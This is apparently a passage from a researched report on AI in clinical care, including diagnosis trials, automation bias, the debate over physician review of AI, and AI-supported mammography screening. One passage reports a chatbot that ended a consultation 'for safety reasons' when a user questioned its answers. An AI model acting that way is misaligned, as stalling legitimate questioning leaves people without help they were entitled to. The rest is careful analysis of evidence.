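To judge urgency well, a person needs some idea of what might be wrong. Doctors call the list of possible explanations a differential diagnosis, and narrow it down with questions and tests. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual, revealing each case in stages. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They usually got the final diagnosis right, but their failure rate on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80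 percent.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because a model passed a question only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. If a case had six plausible explanations, a model failed if it listed only five of them, or if it listed all six plus one implausible disease. By the ordinary measure of accuracy, every model scored between 81 and 90 percent across all types of question. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not give the questions to doctors for comparison.

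The weakness still matters for people using chatbots alone, because they are usually at this first stage, with symptoms but no examination or test results. The condition that the chatbot leaves off its list may be the one that needs urgent care. Rao and colleagues concluded that clinicians and patients could not yet rely on such models for unsupervised decisions about care. But the models did well once they had more information, so the results support caution about the first stage more strongly than they support this general conclusion.

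### Contextual errors by doctors and by chatbots

A patient may be unable to follow a plan even when the diagnosis and level of urgency are correct. In a 2010 paper in Annals of Internal Medicine, Saul Weiner and colleagues studied how often doctors make such contextual errors. Actors posing as patients made 400 visits to 111 internal medicine physicians and secretly recorded the conversations. The physicians did not know which patients were actors.

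One actor played a man whose asthma had got worse. In some visits he mentioned that things had been tough since he lost his job. A physician who asked about this would learn that he could no longer afford his medication, and could switch him to a cheaper drug. Otherwise, the physician might prescribe a higher dose or a stronger drug, which is reasonable treatment for worsening asthma but would not help him if he couldn't afford it.

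The physicians followed up 51 percent of such hints about the patient's circumstances, compared with 63 percent of hints about a medical complication. They made an error-free plan in 73 percent of straightforward visits, 38 percent of visits with a medical complication, 22 percent of visits with a complication in the patient's circumstances, and 9 percent of visits with both.

These figures weaken the argument that a doctor's involvement protects patients from contextual errors. A doctor has a chance to prevent these errors, but the doctors in the study usually missed it. A chatbot that ignored a lost job in most conversations would do about as badly. Chatbots could have an advantage, because a developer can make one ask every patient about cost, transport and help at home without using any of a clinic's time. However, the actors always volunteered the hint, while many of the Oxford participants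 left out facts that were written in front of them.

Tests of chatbots provide little evidence on this. Ramaswamy and colleagues included messages in which the patient mentioned problems with insurance, transport or work, and found no significant effect on triage. That is partly reassuring, since a heart attack is just as urgent for someone without a car. But the test scored only the level of urgency, so a response that told a patient without transport to go to the emergency department would count as correct even if it didn't explain how to get there.

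Comparing chatbots with ideal doctors can be just as misleading in triage. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with physicians in about 1,500 cases. Nurses chose the same level of urgency as the physician in 53.1 percent of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1 percent and Grok 3 in 47.0 percent. Physicians make triage errors too, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard. Still, the results show that a chatbot can match a physician's judgement more often than existing triage does, though another chatbot can do worse on the same cases.

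### What patients know about the decision

Patients may receive accurate advice without knowing that software produced it, why the software reached that result, or how to ask a person to review it. Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that this is already happening in sub-Saharan Africa, and describe three examples.

- **Tanzania.** Software reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis where there is no radiologist. In an early study, it ranked a patient with confirmed tuberculosis above one without it about 84 percent of the time. Brown and Yamoah write that patients do not learn that software read the X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. A patient whom it wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others.
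- **Zambia.** Researchers validated AI for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis, and the eye software then went into clinical use. The published studies cover accuracy, but mostly do not mention whether patients knew about the software or agreed to its use.
- **Ghana.** Mobile phone operators and health platforms offer chatbots that collect symptoms and recommend what to do. For some users this may be the main source of advice on whether to see a clinician, and no enforceable rule requires the service to disclose that it uses AI.

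The paper is more convincing about the lack of rules than about what patients know. Brown and Yamoah did not interview patients, and they acknowledge that no systematic study has measured how patients in the region understand such systems. Their evidence, especially for Zambia, is that publications do not discuss disclosure, but clinic staff may have told patients anyway.

They propose three minimum requirements: plain disclosure in the patient's own language, a way to have a person review the result, and an explanation the patient can use. Disclosure need not be expensive, since a health worker could say one sentence or an app could display a short notice. Human review is harder to provide where the software was adopted because radiologists were scarce, and a review that takes three months to get would do little for someone with tuberculosis.

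People who open ChatGPT generally know that they are using AI, but they more often have trouble understanding what it is for. Lazarus found that the Utah platform's chatbot offered "a diagnosis and treatment plan", while its 36 pages of terms stated that the platform was not a medical provider and that its output was frequently incorrect. A patient who read only the chat would misjudge how far to trust it. Lazarus could ask the chatbot to explain its answers, but when he challenged them, it ended the consultation "for safety reasons" and gave him emergency numbers. Talking to a person cost $39.

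### Explaining a diagnosis

Chatbots are often good at explaining. Even Ramaswamy, who led the triage test, told Fox News that they can be useful for understanding a diagnosis, looking up side effects and answering questions left over from a short appointment. Patients can also use them at any hour and repeat a question as often as they need without delaying other patients.

*Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, a 2025 review, found that studies consistently rated chatbots' answers as highly readable. Their explanations were easier to understand than web pages and materials written by people, on subjects including diabetes, obesity and heart disease. This suggests that a chatbot explains better than a leaflet a doctor might hand out, but because the comparisons were only with written information, they do not show that it explains better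 than a doctor in conversation.

The review also found that people with at least a high school education could easily understand the answers. That leaves out many patients. *CARE-Bench* cites an older survey in which 36 percent of adults had basic health literacy or less. Some of the readability scores also come from formulas that use sentence length and syllables per word. A short, simple sentence scores well even if it is false, and the score does not measure whether the reader understood it. Asking patients to repeat the advice in their own words, as Ankolekar suggests, would test understanding more directly.

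Chatbots also explain some parts of a medical report less reliably than others. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, every model explained the terms in radiology reports accurately more than 97 percent of the time. The models were less accurate about how confident the radiologist was in the diagnosis. On that point, GPT-4o mini's answers were ambiguous or incomplete in 31.5 percent of cases and inaccurate in 6.2 percent, while Grok's were accurate in 92.0 percent. A patient could therefore learn what a "nodule" is and still misjudge how likely it is to be cancer.

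Patients may not notice when an explanation is poor. In the Google study, patients' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings, so a patient who felt well prepared afterward had not necessarily had a conversation that a clinician would consider good.

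## Experiments in which physicians check an AI's advice

A physician should be better able than a patient to notice when an AI's advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving the same cases to physicians, to an AI, and to physicians who could consult the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) unexpectedly found that GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians who could consult it.

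### GPT-4 with and without a physician

The trial ran in late 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models. Fifty American physicians, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as a blood test. All of the physicians could use their normal sources, such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

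Goh and colleagues (2025) then tested 92 physicians on management, meaning the choice of tests and treatment, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The right choice often depends on the patient. A 2-centimetre lump in the lung might call for an immediate biopsy in someone unlikely to return for follow-up, or repeated scans in someone with a short life expectancy.

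| | Diagnosis, 2024 (median score) | Management, 2025 (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

In the diagnosis trial, the 2-point difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −4 to 8). After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. This estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2 to 30) because the researchers ran the model only three times on each case.

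The scores do not show whether the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 and supplied each case in full, while the physicians had to work out for themselves how to use the chatbot, and 14 of the 50 had used it once at most. Some may have asked it a narrow question and never seen an answer that would have scored 92 percent. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave much of the credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a chatbot does quickly and at length.

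The combination did better in the management trial, where physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, after adjustment, and about as well as the model alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this. Adjusting for the length of the answers instead reduced the advantage to 3.7 points.

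The graders gave credit for good suggestions but deducted nothing for bad ones, even dangerous ones. In a separate analysis, 7.7 percent of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5 percent of those written without it were rated as potentially causing severe harm. GPT-4 seems to have made the physicians' plans more complete but not noticeably safer.

### Later studies of physicians working with AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 other physicians on the six diagnostic cases. This time the researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4. The model analysed each case and listed where its conclusions agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own averaged 85 percent. Those who answered first averaged 75 percent, then 82 percent after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI alone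 averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from either group's final score.

Much of the gap in the 2024 trial may therefore have come from how physicians used the chatbot. Physicians' greater familiarity with chatbots by the time of the later trial could also explain some of the improvement. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8 percent).

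The physicians also influenced the AI. In a comparison of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. When it had not seen them, it did so 3 percent of the time. A clinic that uses software to check its physicians should therefore have it analyse each case before it sees their conclusions. Otherwise, its agreement will be weak evidence that they are right.

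Most recent studies have compared AI with physicians instead of testing the two together. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight leading studies, of which only three tested the combination, all with written cases. Two are the trials by Goh and colleagues. In the third, by McDuff and colleagues, 20 physicians worked on 302 difficult cases published in a medical journal. Their ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis 44.4 percent of the time without AI and 51.7 percent with it. The AI alone included it 59.1 percent of the time. None of the four 2026 studies on the list tested physicians and AI together.

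One of those four, by Brodeur and colleagues, used records of 76 real patients in a Boston emergency department. From the first notes taken on arrival, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 67 percent of the time. The two doctors who took the same test scored 55 and 50 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* (2026). These records are better evidence about emergency patients than tidy written cases. But the model did not advise anyone, so the study cannot show whether a doctor would have improved its answers or made them worse.

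*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a test in conditions closer to those in a doctor's office. The AI made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient in a simulated consultation. The researchers noted signs that physicians relied on the AI too much. Few trials have yet followed real patients.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

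To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what physicians do when the AI is wrong. The simplest method is to plant the errors.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for such a trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians who took part had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

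In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

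The effect of a wrong answer is probably larger than these averages indicate, because both groups received correct advice on the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. The loss may have been even larger among participants who read the bad advice, since only about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial did not test whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

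An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

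| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. If regular work with AI weakens radiologists' unaided skill, future reviewers may perform more like the less experienced groups.

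The correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the fall between the two columns overstates how much worse a radiologist does with a wrong suggestion than with none. The radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, and their ratings could not harm a patient. In practice, they might have taken more care, or less at the end of a long list of cases.

Better warnings can reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a green, amber or red signal based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others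 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is promising because the warnings directed physicians' attention to the cases that needed it. But other models can probably recognise an error researchers planted more easily than one caused by a gap in the models' shared training. If the error came from such a gap, all three might approve the bad advice, and a green signal would make the physician less likely to question it.

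### Results from many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better still. When the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance, according to Medical Economics. The magazine also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

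These findings are a serious problem for the view that a second check can only help. However, they are averages over many tasks, and most of the experiments in the meta-analysis may not have involved medicine. In the management trial and the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI came close to the AI's own score. A clinic also has to know in advance whether the software or its physicians are better at a task for its own patients, whereas an experimenter with an answer key can work this out afterwards.

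### When review reduces the number of errors

A simple model shows why review can help with one AI system and do harm with another. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewing physician catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors, but wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct answers. The share of cases that are wrong after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

The physician misses an AI error in a fraction *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one in a fraction (1 − *e*)*o*. Suppose she catches 40 percent of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.40) and wrongly overrides 3 percent of its correct answers (*o* = 0.03). The table gives the results for 1,000 patients.

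| AI's error rate | Errors by AI alone | Caught by physician | Introduced by physician | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4 | 30 | 30.6 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 27.9 | 69.9 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

Review raises a 5 percent error rate to 5.85 percent but cuts a 20 percent rate to 14.4 percent. It breaks even when the physician catches as many errors as she introduces, which happens when

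*e* = *o* ÷ (*c* + *o*) = 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7 percent.

Below that rate, the AI is right so often that the physician adds more errors through occasional wrong overrides than she corrects. If she wrongly overrode only 0.5 percent of correct answers, review would be worthwhile whenever the AI erred in more than about 1.2 percent of cases. A clinic could try to reduce wrong overrides by having a second physician confirm each override.

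The mammography experiment gives a rough estimate of how often an AI must be wrong for physician review to reduce errors. The very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 45.5 percent of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and a wrong rating for 17.7 percent of those with a right one. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than 28 percent of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold would be about 51 percent. The thresholds for practical decisions are probably lower, because a rating can be one step off on the scale without changing what happens to the patient.

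The model also treats the physician's behaviour as fixed, although it probably changes with the quality of the software. A physician who has seen the AI get 500 cases right may stop checking its advice closely. She would then introduce fewer errors but also catch fewer of the AI's.

### Why the severity of errors matters

A simple count of errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary phone call. When the AI's error rate is 5 percent, the physician in the example catches 20 errors and introduces 28.5. Her review still reduces total harm if the errors she catches are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as those she introduces.

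If software renews a blood thinner for a patient with a new stomach ulcer, a physician who stops the renewal may prevent a fatal bleed. She may also delay some safe renewals until she can phone the patients the next day, but most of those patients will come to no harm. If each dangerous renewal counts as 10 units of harm and each needless delay as 1, her review prevents 200 units and adds 28.5.

The errors a physician introduces can also be more harmful than those she catches. For example, she may cause a stroke by wrongly stopping a blood thinner, while the errors she catches may be minor, such as a 90-day supply that should have been 60. Even when the AI errs in 20 percent of cases, review does more harm than good if the errors she introduces are more than about 3.3 times as harmful as those she catches. She is less likely to turn a correct decision into a dangerous one if she can ask for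 more information but cannot change the treatment by herself.

The trials with planted errors do not show which pattern is more common. They measured how good the physicians' reasoning was, not what would have happened to a patient who followed their advice.

### The argument that review will make care worse

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that having physicians approve or monitor an AI's decisions is likely to worsen its performance, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). Their essay says that language models already rival or outperform physicians at taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose skill. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they argue,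 it is also better than the two together. They predict that such AI will be ready for some kinds of clinical work, "maybe many", by 2030.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that if AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, physicians who correct it can introduce errors, and that the better the AI becomes, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake. The model's results are consistent with this. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the physician in the example introduces 30 errors for every 0.4 she catches. The essay also cites a well-documented tendency to distrust advice from software, even after learning that the software is more accurate than people. According to Medical Economics, this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts.

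The general rule is less certain, because an AI can be more accurate than a physician and still benefit from her review, since they may make different mistakes. Suppose the AI errs in 10 percent of cases and the physician, working alone, in 15 percent. If she catches 40 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3 percent of its correct answers, the final error rate is 8.7 percent, lower than either would have alone. The meta-analysis suggests that real physicians often don't achieve this.

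Language models have also not shown close to 99.9 percent accuracy in diagnosing real patients. The 67 percent in the Boston emergency department came from an older model with very little information, and current models may do much better. But doctors also had difficulty making diagnoses from the same information, so they might not catch many of the model's errors.

Some of the essay's evidence also makes physicians look worse than they would in practice. In one comparison it cites, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Written cases give the physician and the AI the same facts, so a family doctor cannot use what she knows about her own patients. Written cases are a fairer test of a physician who approves prescriptions from a queue.

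Three of the four authors have commercial interests in health care or AI. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI. His son Neal is Curai's chief executive. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* (2026). The journal's press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study", although it was an opinion article. The authors' commercial interests are a good reason to check how they chose their evidence, but don't show that their argument is wrong. The oncologist Vinay Prasad thinks it "absolutely possible" that a doctor with AI will do worse than AI alone.

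### Replies to the essay

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that the studies measure steps in care rather than its results. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve quality by measuring such steps, but doing better on them has not always made patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

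This is a strong objection to replacing physicians on the present evidence. It applies equally to claims that physician review protects patients, because the Kenyan clinicians used the AI as an aid and their patients did no better. Ranji therefore wants trials in real clinics that compare AI alone, physicians alone, and the two together, and that measure patients' health, safety and experience.

Emanuel agrees that too few studies have taken place in real clinics. He says such trials are hard to run because autonomous AI lacks rules on approval, liability and payment. The cardiologist Eric Topol drew a more cautious conclusion from the shortage of studies, commenting that AI's superiority "remains unproven".

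The American Medical Association defends a wider idea of what physicians do. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is practicing medicine. In a framework published the same week as the essay, the association said that physicians remain responsible for clinical judgement and human connection. Whyte wrote on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that medicine "is not a collection of tasks".

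That may be true of medicine as a whole without contradicting the essay's main claim. A patient may want a physician to explain a cancer diagnosis and help her choose a treatment, yet be safer if the physician does not alter the software's reading of her scan. The association represents physicians, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte objected that many of the studies were simulations and that some did not support the thesis. He also cited research showing that patients often communicate poorly with chatbots, as the Oxford participants did. An AI that diagnoses well from a physician's summary may do much worse without one. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the essay was a forecast about the next four.

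Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the argument. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicted that the best care would come from physicians working with AI, but he now agrees that the human sometimes makes the result worse. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he also expects AI to learn to pick out the essentials of a messy real case, which many physicians had thought only people could do. But he thinks the essay is too optimistic about technology because it gives little weight to what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints.

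### Responsibility without protection

In the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues also doubt that review makes patients safer, but they are mainly concerned with who is blamed. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone acts on it. This recommendation relies on what Toro-Tobon and colleagues call a "fragile assumption", that busy clinicians can also find errors in software whose reasoning they cannot see. If the assumption is false, physicians become answerable for a system they cannot reliably check.

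Fear of blame may make review less effective. Suppose that liability for overriding the software, as in the article's thyroid example, makes physicians reluctant to disagree, so that they catch only 20 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly override 1 percent of its correct answers. If the software errs in 5 percent of cases, review would leave 49.5 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 50. Patients would be barely safer than with the software alone, but a physician would have signed off on every remaining error.

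Holding developers responsible for their software's mistakes, a responsibility the maker of IDx-DR accepted, would remove some of that pressure. It would not give physicians more time to look at a scan or make them better at recognising a wrong answer. Those depend on how many cases a clinic asks them to review in an hour and whether it measures which errors they catch.

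## AI in breast and bowel cancer screening

Breast screening allows a stricter test of clinical oversight than written cases do, because the patients are real and many of the cancers missed at screening are found within a year or two. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If they disagree, a third radiologist or a joint discussion determines whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, in programmes short of radiologists.

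AI can save some of that work by replacing one or both readers. The largest randomised trial replaced one reader for most women and never replaced both.

### How MASAI divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

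A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram. The score determined how many people looked at it, but could not clear a woman by itself.

About 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 1,000 women, that means about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45 percent fewer. The trial reported a reduction of 44.2 percent.

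*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
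| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found the extra cancers without many more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2 percent of the AI group and 2.0 percent of the other group, and that 1.5 percent of each group had a false positive.

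### Why interval cancers are the better test

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Either the screening missed the cancer, or the cancer grew soon afterwards.

Judging a screening programme only by how many cancers it detects can make it look better than it is. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of them raises the detection rate while exposing women to surgery they did not need. Finding more slow-growing cancers is less likely to reduce the number of interval cancers, which become apparent soon after a clear screen. The interval cancer rate cannot fall to zero, however. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021)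 reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and found that the readers had missed some of the cancers, while others had left only minimal signs or were not visible at all.

In MASAI, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent and narrowly did, with a ratio between the groups of 0.88 and a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reproduces a press release that announced a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses. The data are compatible with that reduction, but also with no change or a modest increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues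 present those counts as descriptive only.

In MASAI, radiologists working with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps larger and harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. MASAI followed only one round of screening, so it cannot show how many were of each kind. Finding harmless cancers also raises measured sensitivity, so the increase in sensitivity may partly reflect such cancers. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are more often harmless.

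The MASAI trial is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely do the work of two for most women. It had no group without a radiologist, so it cannot show what the remaining radiologist contributed. According to AJMC, MASAI researcher Jessie Gommers said the results do not support replacing health professionals but might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

*Performance across different versions* applied the version of Transpara used in MASAI to past Norwegian mammograms, and 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have had to notice the other 12.9 percent. Only 45.0 percent of interval cancers scored 10. A newer version raised the share to 93.5 percent for cancers found at screening but left it almost unchanged for interval cancers.

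An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did compare AI alone with two radiologists on the same mammograms. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). That is an impressive result for detection, but no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

### When AI alone clears the mammogram

A Spanish trial called AITIC, published in March 2026 by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, came closer to screening without a radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the method. Transpara again scored each examination from 1 to 10. The researchers counted examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Separately, two radiologists read every examination as usual, without AI, so each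 of the 31,301 women served as her own comparison.

| | Software clears low scores, radiologists read the rest | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations nobody read | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Known cancers missed | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with just over a third of the work, but it also recalled about 7 more women per 1,000. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate met the trial's standard for being no worse. OncoDaily reports that it did not. OncoDaily is probably right, because the rate rose by 14.8 percent and the trial allowed a rise of only 5 percent.

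Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in examinations that the software had cleared, or about one in every 1,800 cleared. The other 13 were in examinations with higher scores, but the radiologists reading with AI did not recall the women. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 11 with the 54 cancers that standard reading missed. This makes the product look better than a full comparison would, because it includes all the known misses of standard reading but leaves out the 13 that radiologists missed when reading with AI.

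The 11 cancers are also a minimum, because a cancer in a cleared examination was counted only if the standard readers found it. Interval cancers would normally reveal any that the readers also missed, but OncoDaily notes that the design could not assess interval cancers. Both strategies covered the same women, so a cancer that either one found did not remain to appear later.

All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support, so the overall gain also does not show that leaving mammograms unread is harmless. Clearing examinations without a reader saved time but could not find any cancers. A programme could keep the AI support and still have someone read the low-scoring examinations.

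The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 11 missed cancers a single radiologist would have caught. ScreenPoint says that only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything in 91 percent of them, which fits 10 of the 11. If the radiologist had a one-in-two chance of spotting each of those 10, and would have spotted the eleventh, she would have caught about 6. She would have had to read 19,917 mammograms, or about 3,300 for each cancer caught. That might be worthwhile in a programme with enough radiologists, but one with a long waiting list might save more lives by using the same hours to examine women it has already recalled.

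Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although fewer than half of all the women had it. Among women who had tomosynthesis, the AI strategy cut the work by 65.5 percent but did not find significantly more cancers, so the case for automatic clearance in this group rests on saved time. According to ScreenPoint's page, regulators have not approved Transpara to clear mammograms on its own, and doctors should not manage patients solely on its analysis.

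*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study that used AI more cautiously. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the software had flagged for recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed her mammogram. The software could therefore lead to extra recalls but could not prevent any. This arrangement uses the software to catch cancers the radiologists miss and protects patients from the software's own misses, but it adds work.

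Automatic clearance also depends on the cut-off score staying accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers testing Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service first set the cut-off using past images. They then ran the AI on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and the data differed enough that they had to reset the cut-off. Radiologists who read every image may notice that the software has begun to miss cancers, but a programme that leaves cleared images unread has to check for this deliberately.

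Checking a sample would help less than it does for prescriptions, because cancers are so rare among cleared mammograms. A 5% sample of the 19,917 cleared in Córdoba, about 1,000 examinations, would contain one of the 11 missed cancers about half the time. A programme could notice a fault sooner by watching for a change in the share of women who receive low scores. Interval cancers would be the surest evidence, but they take up to two years to collect.

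### The Polish colonoscopy study

These trials measured what clinicians achieve with AI, but did not test whether using it regularly changes what they can do without it. The most widely cited evidence for deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided skill after regular work with AI, comes from bowel examinations.

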